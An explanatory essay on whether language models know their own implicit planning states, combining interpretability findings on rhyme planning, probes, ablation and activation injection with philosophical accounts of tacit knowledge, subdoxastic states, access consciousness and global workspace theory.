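# Planning States Inside Language Models and What the Model Itself Knows

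## What does it mean to ask whether a language model knows its plan?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude compose their answers by making that prediction over and over. Although the program writes one small piece at a time, it can settle on a later word in advance, and rhyming verse is a simple example. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the model's internal activity at the start of the second line contained a state that stood for "fight". When the researchers replaced it with the state for "light", "coming fight" became "morning light", so the word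 before the rhyme changed too. The first team to find something similar was surprised. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers had set out to show that an earlier model did not plan its rhymes.

Here, a *planning state* is an internal state that represents a later word or choice and helps cause both it and the words leading up to it. It differs from a plan that the model writes out, such as an outline before an essay. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it is in the hidden activity. The puzzle is whether a model knows its implicit plans, since it can read a written outline back like any other text. People usually know roughly what they are about to say, and can report it or change their minds. But a speaker's tongue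 also moves into place for a consonant during the vowel before it, and few speakers know that this happens. A model's internal state that represents "fight" could resemble either case.

### How a model carries its work forward

The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the line break. At each step it takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text. This is called *autoregressive generation*, and it has no step for going back and changing a token.

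A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. Before the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the vector for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

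Part of each layer works on one position at a time. The other part, *attention*, moves information between positions. It consists of many units called heads, and each head does two separable things: it decides how much weight to give each position, and it copies something from those positions. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to it, the head adds to position $i$ the quantity

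$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are tables of numbers, learned in training, that fix what the head picks up and how it writes it down. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

In the couplet, by the time the model writes "Prepared", it has already run its layers over "night" and the line break that follows. Whatever those layers computed is stored in the vectors at those positions, where attention can read it at any point in the second line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B, an open-weight model, that attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it throughout the second line.

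One step therefore passes more to the next than the written text. The program also stores what attention needs from earlier positions, in the key-value cache. This storage only saves computation, since running the text through the model again without the cache gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. An undisturbed model therefore has no private record beyond what its weights and the text already determine. But its earlier computation can still affect later words through the stored states, as well as through the words it produced. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* by altering the stored states of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while keeping the text the same. They fixed the first exchange of a conversation word for word and, while the model processed it, added to the middle layers a vector associated with a concept such as death or programming.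 Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anything had been injected. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the injection made almost no difference (0.2% against 0.3%), so the ability is fragile. But because the text was identical with and without the injection, the difference can only have travelled through the stored states.

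### Reading a state and intervening on it

Researchers can *read* a vector in the residual stream without changing the model's computation, or they can *intervene* by changing the vector and letting the computation continue. To read it, they can use a probe or a lens. A probe is a small auxiliary model, often a single linear formula, that they train to predict some property from the vector. A lens translates the vector into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to a vector from a middle layer.

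To illustrate the main interventions, suppose a tiny model has a residual stream of only three numbers. The first tracks the word "stone", the second tracks "bone", and the third covers everything else. After the line "The farmer crossed the field alone", the model's vector at the line break is (4, 1, 7). Without intervention, it continues "and sat to rest upon a stone".

| Operation | What the researcher does | Vector afterwards |
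|---|---|---|
| Reading | A probe looks at the first two numbers and returns "stone" | (4, 1, 7) |
| Ablation | Sets the "stone" number to zero | (0, 1, 7) |
| Steering | Adds 5 to the "bone" number | (4, 6, 7) |
| Swap | Exchanges the "stone" and "bone" numbers | (1, 4, 7) |
| Patching | Copies in the vector from a run on a different first line | (0, 5, 2) |

The researcher then makes the swap and lets the model write. If it still produces "and sat to rest upon a stone", the vector carried the word, as the probe indicated, but did not affect the line. If the result is "and sat to rest upon a bone", the state controls the last word and nothing before it. If the model writes "and watched his dog dig up a bone", the state has also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use *forward planning* for an internal state causing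 a particular later word, and *backward planning* for that same state causing earlier words that set up that word. They require both to call it planning.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and concepts lie along overlapping directions in them, so an intervention rarely changes only one concept. Steering in particular can mislead, because a hard enough push towards "bone" may make a model produce the word even if it would never have formed that state unaided. Ablation and swaps are better evidence of what the model was already doing, because they remove or replace a state that was already there.

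Predicting a model's future tokens from its activations with a probe does not prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although such counting takes no planning. Probes also pick up information that the model never uses.

The way models are trained gives a subtler reason for caution. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total prediction error, summed over all the positions in a text. What the model computes at one position can affect its error at every later one, so training can reward computation that helps predict later tokens but not the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *pre-caching*. The alternative explanation, which they call *breadcrumbs*, is that the features that best predict the next token also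 happen to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier computations. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, ordinary models did well and myopic ones did badly. On natural language, the blocking made little difference to the performance of small models of the GPT-2 class, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but in the larger Pythia 2.8B pre-caching was no longer negligible.

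*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests Gemma 2 with linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and examines which features the maps rely on. At every distance, pre-cached features contributed less than features serving the immediate prediction. A future word can therefore be read from a model's vectors even if the model hasn't prepared for it. These experiments used general text, where much of what comes next resembles what came before, so they don't settle what happens in a couplet, where the rhyme constrains a word several places ahead.

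### Three questions about one state

"Does the model know its plan?" is easy to confuse with two other questions, and people often cite evidence about one of the three as if it answered another.

1. Does some internal state carry information about the later word?
2. Does that state shape what the model writes?
3. Does the system know what it is going to write?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines carrying information statistically, using the standard measure, mutual information. If $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about some quantity $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one has learned $Y$, then $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, and $Y$ carries information about $X$ whenever this is above zero. This condition is very easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the printing works.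 Yetman says that the map represents the streets and not the ink, because a traveller's behaviour depends on what it shows about streets and on nothing it shows about ink. On this account, a state in a model represents something if the system can exploit the information the state carries about that thing, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to it, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

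That condition concerns whether the state shapes the output. Take the prompt "The capital of Texas", which a model continues with "is" and then "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen suppose that a state for "Austin" is already present at the word "Texas", and that ablating it would stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but backward planning would also require the state to help produce "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas.

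Yetman stays neutral on whether a model's representations amount to beliefs or knowledge, and notes that a system can use a representation to which it has no introspective access. Standard examples in cognitive science include the states people use to detect visual edges or parse sentences, which they can't report on.

### Two answers to the question about knowledge

One answer draws on representationalism, a view that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces to philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this view, a system believes something if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role in the system. If a state represents "stone" as the coming rhyme and steers the line towards it, then on this answer that is enough for the model to know where the line is going, even if it can't say so.

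Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a related position using the more modest term *tacit knowledge*, taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaving in accordance with it, but less than having it written down somewhere inside. For example, the behaviour of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the network must have an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and produces the sorting, so that altering the structure would predictably alter the behaviour. Planning states appear to meet that standard, though Budding has in mind lasting rules and facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, whereas a plan for one line of verse lasts only a moment. Budding also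 notes the standing objection that this may not count as knowledge, which philosophers usually tie to justified true belief and to a grasp of the concepts involved.

Under the other, stricter answer, a system knows its plan only if it can use the plan to report, reason and make corrections, as well as to produce the line. Suppose we stop the invented model after "and sat to rest" and ask which word it is heading towards. Can it name "stone"? Can it tell us how many letters the word has, or whether it would also rhyme with "moon"? If we mention that the previous verse already ended in "stone", can it pick another ending before it gets there? The model might fail all of these tests even if its planning state guides the line perfectly.

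Such a gap has been found in arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. On the causal answer, the model can be said to know its real method tacitly. On the more demanding answer it does not, because its description comes from something other than the method it used. It is uncertain how far this carries over to plans, since a method of adding is hard to put into words, whereas a planning state already represents a word. A model might well be able to report its plan but not its method of adding.

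A correct report would not by itself show that a model knows its plan. Anyone who reads "and sat to rest upon a" can guess "stone", and the model can make the same guess from the same text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a genuine self-report to be accurate and to be caused by the internal state through a route that does not pass through the words the model has already produced. The same work observes that introspection can exist without verbal report, as it may in some animals, so the absence of a report does not show that the model doesn't know its plan.

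Both answers define knowledge by what a state does, but they disagree about how much it has to do. Under the causal answer, a model knows its plan if the plan guides the line it writes. The more demanding answer also requires that the model be able to use the plan in activities that played no part in writing the line.

Without settling whether a language model has experiences, we can ask whether it could name, halfway through a line, the word it is planning toward. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from understanding that involves a body and experience, and attributes only the functional kind to models. The study of the soldier couplet takes no position on experience, though it borrows the term *access consciousness*, which is purely functional and refers to information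 that a system has available for reasoning, speech and action.

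## What separates a person's knowledge from a state of one of their parts?

Philosophers used cases about people to debate how much an internal state has to do before it counts as knowledge, long before anyone could look inside a language model. Suppose a woman looks across a room and can tell that the chair is nearer than the table. Her visual system works this out partly by comparing the images in her two eyes, and she knows nothing about the comparison unless she has studied vision. Yet some state in her head carries the result and helps cause her judgement. If carrying information and having effects were enough for knowledge, she would know about the comparison as well as about the chair.

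### Dennett's two levels

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the usual terms for this contrast in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), with pain as his main example. A man touches a hot stove and pulls his hand away. If we ask why, he can say that it hurt. But he can't say how he could tell that it hurt, or how he knew the pain was in his hand, because he didn't find out by doing something else first. Dennett thought that explanation in terms of the man and his sensations stops there, and that to go further we have to turn to "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system", which includes signals from the skin and the muscles they set off. An account at that level can explain the movement in great detail without using the word "pain".

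We ascribe states and actions to a whole agent at the *personal level*, as in "she knows the shop is shut", and to the agent's parts at the *subpersonal level*. Zoe Drayson, in her entry on the distinction for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a 1974 model of working memory by the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch. The model divides a person's ability to do mental arithmetic among several components. We ascribe the arithmetic to the person, and the storing and rehearsing of speech-like sounds to one of the components.

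Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ascribe to a part what only the whole can do. Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of the brain turn out to do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness justifies stretching the words. A researcher who writes that an attention head "looks for" the rhyme word is stretching words in the same way. The description may be fair to the head and still leave open whether the model is looking for anything.

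Philosophers have read the distinction between personal and subpersonal in two ways. On the standard reading, as Drayson explains, it separates two kinds of explanation, which can both describe the same thing, just as classical and statistical mechanics can describe the same physical system. Others classify the states themselves as personal or subpersonal. The choice matters for a state that represents a coming rhyme. On the standard reading, the state could belong to a part of the model and also make it true that the model is planning to end on "fight". On the other reading, the state must be either personal or subpersonal, and we need a criterion to tell which.

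Jennifer Hornsby wants to keep Dennett's original distinction between the personal and sub-personal levels. In *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), she complains that many philosophers have come to use "sub-personal" very loosely, and that Dennett himself gave up the idea that the personal level is autonomous, meaning that its explanations stand on their own. Hornsby argues that we can recognize mental causation, as when someone acts because of what they think or want, only at the personal level. For example, we can explain that a man pulled his hand away because it hurt, and also that nerve signals made his muscles contract. On her view, the second explanation doesn't replace the first or reveal its real meaning, and psychologists can go on studying the parts without interference.

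This has an awkward consequence for experiments on models. When researchers replaced the state for "fight" with the state for "light" and the line changed to suit, they learned something about a mechanism. If Hornsby is right, that alone cannot show that the model wrote "coming" because it meant to end on "fight". For that, the model would have to be the sort of thing that acts for reasons, and no intervention on a vector could establish this by itself. Many cognitive scientists would ask for less. Drayson notes that they usually mean by "person" just an individual or a cognitive system, and are willing to ascribe competence in a language to an AI system or personality traits to a rat. (Which thing the whole agent would be in an AI system is a separate problem.)

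We still have to decide which abilities and states to ascribe to the whole. Conscious awareness is too strict a test. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", and we credit them with the ability to order adjectives although most have never noticed the pattern. Drayson considers an alternative test, integration, on which an ability belongs to the person when it is suitably bound up with the person's behaviour.

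### Stich's two marks

The most detailed attempt to find what marks the difference is Stich (1978), *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Stich coined *subdoxastic*, from the Greek word for belief, to describe states that help produce our beliefs but aren't beliefs. One of his examples is an experiment by the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people random patterns of black and white dots on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one pattern to each eye. When the patterns were identical, people saw a flat surface. When Julesz moved a section of one pattern sideways, it seemed to float in front of the rest or lie behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or towards the ears. Neither pattern contains any clue to depth on its own, so the visual system must have measured the difference between them. The viewer comes to believe that some dots look nearer, but she can't say why.

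The first mark of a belief is that the believer has access to it. An adult who believes something will normally agree with it if asked, can usually say that she believes it, and becomes conscious of it when she attends to it. Stich adds that this holds only if she is cooperative, paying attention and free of any mechanism that blocks the process, which leaves room for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis. Julesz's viewers meet these conditions and are aware of the apparent depth, but they have no access to the measurement behind it.

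The second mark is what Stich calls inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any other. Suppose a vision scientist believes that a certain dot falls slightly further towards the nose on the left retina than its partner does on the right. She could have learned this from a colleague or an instrument, and if she also believes that such a shift means the equipment is faulty, she'll conclude that it is. A state in a viewer's visual system can represent the same fact about the dot, but a colleague's word can't produce that state, and probably no belief can either. The state leads to judgements about depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene, but the viewer won't draw any conclusion about the equipment from it, even if she believes that such a shift means the equipment is faulty.

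The same is true of grammar. Suppose a speaker's brain stores and uses a grammatical rule $r$, and the speaker comes to believe that if $r$ holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who also believes $r$ will infer that Chomsky is mistaken, while an ordinary speaker whose brain only stores $r$ won't. Both have the information in their heads, but a person can combine $r$ with the conditional to draw the conclusion only if they believe $r$.

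Both examples involve contents that most people have no words for, so the lack of access is unsurprising. A planned word is different, since a model that can write "fight" has the word. A third example of Stich's is closer to this case. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman that were almost identical, except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't point to any difference. Some might well have noticed the pupils if asked about them, so the original state may have been a belief they hadn't attended to, like a belief about one's mother's maiden name.

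Stich thinks the two cases differ. A question about the maiden name brings to mind a belief the person already had, whereas a question about the pupils starts a process that produces a new belief, perhaps with help from the old state. He thinks this because the old state was isolated from the person's other beliefs. Suppose a man has noticed that the earlobes are also larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger, he could conclude that several features had changed, but he is unlikely to do so until he notices the pupils. The same doubt arises when a researcher interrupts a model and asks which word it is heading for, because a correct answer might be a new guess prompted by the question.

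### Evans's rat

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, distinguished beliefs from other states by what they can be used for. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), he describes a rat that falls ill after eating a poisonous food and avoids it from then on. Evans thought we shouldn't literally say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, and Wright (1986) sets out why in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from the family, or feed it to them. They could also take a little more each day to build up resistance, swallow a large amount to commit suicide, or take just enough to be too ill to keep an unwelcome appointment. The belief is, in Evans's phrase, at the service of indefinitely many projects, whereas the rat's state serves only one. Calling that state a belief adds nothing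 to the fact that the food made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it.

Wright imagines a rat that carries the poison to a rival's feeding place, keeps her young away from it and drops some into the experimenter's tea. We would then have a reason to talk about what she believes and wants, so the example doesn't depend on anything special about rats. Evans's test therefore requires more than Stich's second mark, which concerns how a state combines with other beliefs. The state would also have to lead to different behaviour if the agent wanted something different.

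John Campbell, another philosopher, objected that some real knowledge has few uses, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that what matters is whether the person's behaviour would vary with their other beliefs and desires, not how many uses people actually find for the knowledge. Someone who knows the plot could tell it to a friend or keep quiet to avoid spoiling the book.

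A plan looks more like an intention than a belief. If I intend not to eat something, I show it by not eating it, but Wright points out that people also show their intentions in failed attempts and in anything else they think will help. A mere disposition does not show itself in all these ways. Someone with an intention can see several ways of carrying it out and can change course if the first is blocked. Similarly, a model with a planning state for a rhyme should find another way to reach it if something unexpected turns up in the middle of the line.

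### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Evans still thought that speakers have some internal structure corresponding to the rules of their language. He showed what it could be using an invented language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 possible sentences. One theory of meaning for this language states the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives a meaning to each of the twenty words and adds a rule for combining them, making twenty-one statements. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's grasp of the 100 sentences fits both equally well.

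The two theories differ over what goes on inside the speaker. The list of 100 meanings implies 100 separate states, while the word-by-word theory implies twenty, each of which helps to explain the response to ten sentences. How a speaker gains or loses understanding can provide evidence, since a speaker with twenty states should understand a new combination of familiar words straight away, and damage to the state for one name should disrupt all ten sentences that contain it. Wright agrees that such findings would be highly significant but doubts that they favour the word-by-word theory, because one could keep the list and add that a single physical state lies behind ten of its meanings. That account would cover the same causal facts without mentioning anyone's knowledge of what a name refers to.

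Martin Davies developed the idea into the account of tacit knowledge that Budding applies to language models. Its main requirement is causal systematicity. Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist sights, answering "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" for the Brandenburg Gate. It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might process every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through one mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The network tacitly knows where the tower is only in the second case. An engineer can test which case holds by intervening, because changing a shared mechanism changes all the answers about the tower together, while changing one memorised sentence leaves the others as they were.

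Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs with a shared meaning have a shared physical property that makes the same mechanism process them. He argued in 1990 that neural networks fail this last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single pattern for a mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that this condition is too strict, because language models give similar words similar vectors, and this can be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

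As evidence that this happens, Budding cites 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to the part of certain middle layers that works on one position at a time. They then edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to other ways of asking about the tower and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edit had reached a common factor.

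Budding calls the evidence preliminary. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the layers the tracing had picked out. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researchers found where the model stores the fact. The knowledge may be spread over several layers. Some edits also failed to generalise or affected facts they should have left alone.

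When a model writes a couplet, the clearest candidate for tacit knowledge is its lasting ability to lead up to a chosen ending. If, across many couplets, one mechanism adjusts the earlier words to fit whatever end word the model has selected, the model tacitly knows how to prepare a rhyme. The momentary state for "fight" has the right structure on a small scale, since the rhyme and the word before it had a common cause, though the state is not a rule or a fact. Davies's account doesn't require the model to be able to mention the word or use it for anything else. Evans's rat could qualify too, if one mechanism makes it avoid the food whether it sees or smells it.

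### How firm is the line?

Stich called subdoxastic states "largely" isolated, with a "comparatively limited" range of inferences, but did not say how limited the range must be. Drayson finds a similar problem with the idea of integration, since it isn't settled how much is needed or whether reflexes count as the right sort of behaviour. This leaves some real cases unclear. For example, someone may sincerely defend anti-racist views yet follow racial stereotypes in a timed sorting task. The bias is the person's own if a state belongs to them whenever it guides behaviour, but not if they must also be able to introspect and endorse it. Further facts about the sorting task would not settle which criterion to use.

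A difference of degree can be large, and the measurement of dots on the retina is very far from an ordinary belief. But the question of whether a model knows what is in its planning state may not have a simple yes-or-no answer, because the state might affect the model's answers to direct questions without affecting its reasoning about anything else.

With practice, a person also seems able to come to know a state of one of their parts. A student of phonetics, for example, can learn to notice tongue movements that other speakers make unknowingly. This seems to threaten the distinction between the two kinds of states. One reply, suggested by Stich's treatment of the pupils, is that practice creates a new belief while the old state remains a state of the part. This could be tested, at least in principle, by disturbing the old state. If the trained report changes as a result, practice has made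 the report depend on that state; if it doesn't, the report depends on something else.

Philosophers may also have misclassified some states. Evans treated a speaker's grasp of what individual words contribute to sentences as a mere disposition. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of facts and principles about meaning, and that this knowledge is part of their competence. On this view, the knowledge is implicit rather than tacit, because speakers can access it but don't usually spell it out.

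Another difficulty is that a state can have one of the two marks, access and integration, without the other. A blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax holds, and who believes that if it holds Chomsky is mistaken, but who never infers that Chomsky is mistaken. One natural verdict is that this person believes the principle but reasons badly with it, in which case access matters more than integration. Stich ended by asking why the two marks go together in people, and had only a hunch that it was no accident. The reason may not hold for a language model, so researchers have to test for each mark separately.

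Gilbert Harman had already tried to do without the boundary. He argued that perception is inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that inference uses beliefs, so even those stimulations are beliefs of a kind. Stich accepts that there may be inference at every stage but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe. Harman was unwilling to say that ordinary people have beliefs about their retinas, and suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks the content is easy enough to state, and that we hesitate to call the state a belief because it lacks the two marks of belief, as the person has no access to it and can do very little with it.

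Robert Rupert goes further and questions whether there is a separate personal level at all. He thinks cognitive science explains behaviour through many mechanisms and representations working together, and doesn't need a further layer of states that belong to the person. Drayson connects this position with Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiments, which measured the brain activity that builds up before a voluntary movement. Such findings can make it seem that no coherent self at the personal level does the deciding.

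Hornsby would answer that without the personal level we lose sight of people acting for reasons, which is what we wanted to explain. This will persuade only those who already think that such explanations stand on their own. Dänzer's *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) defends the distinction more modestly. It applies the distinction first to descriptive statements and only derivatively to explanations, and it takes no side on contested theories of the mind. On this view, "She can tell that the chair is nearer" and "her visual system compared the two images" are different sorts of statement, even if Rupert is right about what exists. But we can no longer use the distinction to determine which states a person knows about. We can still use Stich's marks and Evans's test for that, and they survive Rupert's objection fairly well, because we can restate them as a difference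 between states that many processes can use and states that serve only one or two.

### What each mark predicts for a planned word

This example again uses the invented model that will go on to write "and sat to rest upon a stone". Each account leads to a different experiment on the state for "stone", and the last two columns give the results that would count for and against.

| Standard | Experiment | The state meets it if | The state fails it if |
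|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause (Davies) | Swap "stone" for "bone" after many different first lines | The rhyme and the words before it change together | Only the last word changes, or only one memorised line |
| Access (Stich) | Stop the model partway and ask for the word, with and without the swap | It answers "stone", and "bone" after the swap | It gives the same answer either way |
| Inference (Stich) | Say beforehand that poems ending on a kind of rock go in the blue folder, then ask partway which folder to use | It picks the blue folder, and stops doing so after the swap | The swap changes the line but not the choice of folder |
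| Many projects (Evans) | Ask the model partway to give a friend a clue to the word, or to mislead a rival about it | The same state leads to a good clue or to a false trail, as the task requires | The state helps to write the line and does nothing else |
| Adaptability (Wright) | Force the unexpected word "beneath" after "rest" | The model finds another route, such as "beneath a standing stone" | It loses the rhyme or writes nonsense |

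In the access and inference tests, the swap rules out a guess from the written words. Such a guess would be like Hess's subjects looking at the photographs again after someone had mentioned the pupils. Stich's second mark also concerns how a state comes about. A vision scientist can form her belief about the dots because someone tells her, but her visual system can't form its state that way. So if the state for "stone" is like a belief, it should also form when the user announces that the line will end on that word, or gives a riddle whose answer is "stone".

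## When is information available to a whole system?

To apply Stich's marks or Evans's test, we need to know how widely a system can use a piece of information. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this in people for decades, and some of their best evidence comes from patients who can use visual information in only one or two ways.

### Blindsight

People with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have a blind area in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they say "Nothing". But if the experimenter makes them guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some of them reliably guess right. Some can also shape a hand correctly to grasp an object that they say they can't see. This is *blindsight*. Information about the line has reached the brain and affects what the patient says, yet he can do little else with it. The psychologist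 Tony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind area. (The philosopher Ned Block, who discusses the case, thinks such patients probably can't make out shapes there well enough to recognise a glass anyway.)

The psychologist Daniel Schacter's model of the mind could explain this. A specialised part of the visual system registers that the line is vertical. The injury has cut its connection to the system that controls reasoning and deliberate action, but a direct connection to the patient's responses survives, and its influence can be enough to decide between two possible answers. This is speculative, though it fits the odd finding that the most passive patients guess best. Perhaps the others use their own guessing strategies, which override the weaker signal.

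Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, used blindsight to separate two meanings of "consciousness": experience and access consciousness. He defined a person's state as access conscious if having it makes its content poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He included the word "rational" to exclude the blindsight patient's guesses. He did not require control of speech, because he wanted the definition to allow chimpanzees to have such states.

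Real blindsight patients can only choose from a short list of alternatives that someone else offers. Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. He sees nothing in the blind area, but the knowledge that it contains a horizontal line pops into his head, the way some people know the time without checking. He can mention the line in conversation or draw conclusions from it. No such patient seems to exist, but the example shows how information that only steered a forced guess could become freely usable. Block admits that access comes in degrees, and that he placed the boundary between the real and imagined patients partly to suit his argument.

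A language model's planning state could be in either position. The invented model from the earlier examples would resemble the ordinary patient if, partway through "and sat to rest upon a stone", it could pick "stone" when asked to choose between "stone" and "bone" but couldn't use the word for anything else.

An ordinary patient can reason about the line once he has heard himself say "vertical" and believed it. Block does not count this as access to the original visual state, because the patient is reasoning from a new state that came from hearing himself. The same restriction should apply to language models. After a model has answered "stone", it can work out the number of letters from the written word, even if it could not have used the planning state to do so.

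### What "poised" means

Block used "poised" to mean "ready and waiting", as an animal poised to attack is on the verge of attacking. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* shows why Block needed such a strong word. In one example, Stoljar sees a Tintin book on the floor, and seeing it disposes him to reach for it if he wants it and to say that it is there if someone asks. Nearly every belief, intention or perception brings dispositions like these, so a definition that required only dispositions would make nearly every mental state access conscious.

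Tyler Burge objected that being poised is not enough for consciousness. He might be imagining a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works on a philosophical problem in the background. He could turn to the philosophical thoughts at any moment and use them for any purpose, but until he does, they are unconscious. Block then changed his definition to require that a representation be globally *broadcast* for free use in reasoning and action. Stoljar doubts that this helps. "For free use" still describes what could happen to the thoughts, and if Block means that some process must actually be using them, the background thoughts may qualify too, because a solution that suddenly comes to mind must have come from somewhere. Stoljar prefers to keep the original definition and add that the state must be poised because the person is attending to its content.

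Burge's example is a problem for a definition of consciousness, but much less of a problem for an account of knowledge. The man imagining Salisbury surely knows the philosophy he isn't attending to, just as people know their own address while thinking about lunch. A model might likewise know its plan even if, at that moment, it uses the plan only to write the line.

### The global workspace

The term "broadcast" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars started from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). Each is fast and largely independent of the others, which is efficient until a task needs several of them to cooperate. The workspace lets them share information. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist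 Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version for the brain, the *global neuronal workspace*, in which neurons with long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex.

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), use the example of a driver who notices the fuel light come on. At first, her visual system processes the light alongside everything else on the dashboard and the road. This kind of processing can be extensive even when she notices nothing. In experiments, people process the written word "four" more efficiently just after being shown a digit "4" that they did not notice, so the brain must have extracted the digit's meaning.

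The workspace can hold very little at once, so the light competes for entry with the road, the radio and whatever the driver was thinking about. When researchers show a different picture to each eye, people see only one at a time, while the brain still processes the other unconsciously. Perceiving one item can also delay or prevent perceiving the next. Attention strengthens some candidates, but a person can attend to something without becoming aware of it.

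If the light wins, activity suddenly amplifies itself about a quarter of a second after the stimulus and spreads through much of the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache call this *ignition*. A stimulus that doesn't cause ignition produces only a brief wave of activity in specialised areas. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the brain's responses fall into two distinct groups, with ignition on some trials and not on others. Researchers found a similar pattern in a single neuron that responded to pictures of the World Trade Center. It hardly fired when a picture appeared for 33 milliseconds. At 66 milliseconds or more it fired strongly, but mostly on the trials in which the person recognised the picture.

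The workspace then holds the information and broadcasts it, making it available to all the other processors. The driver can say that the tank is nearly empty, remember a petrol station she passed yesterday, and decide to turn round. She can also put the information through several operations in a row, as when someone works out 3 × 4 and then adds 2. Dehaene and colleagues think this is possible only with conscious information. In the car itself, the fuel signal only switches on a light, so the car will drive past petrol stations marked on its own satellite map.

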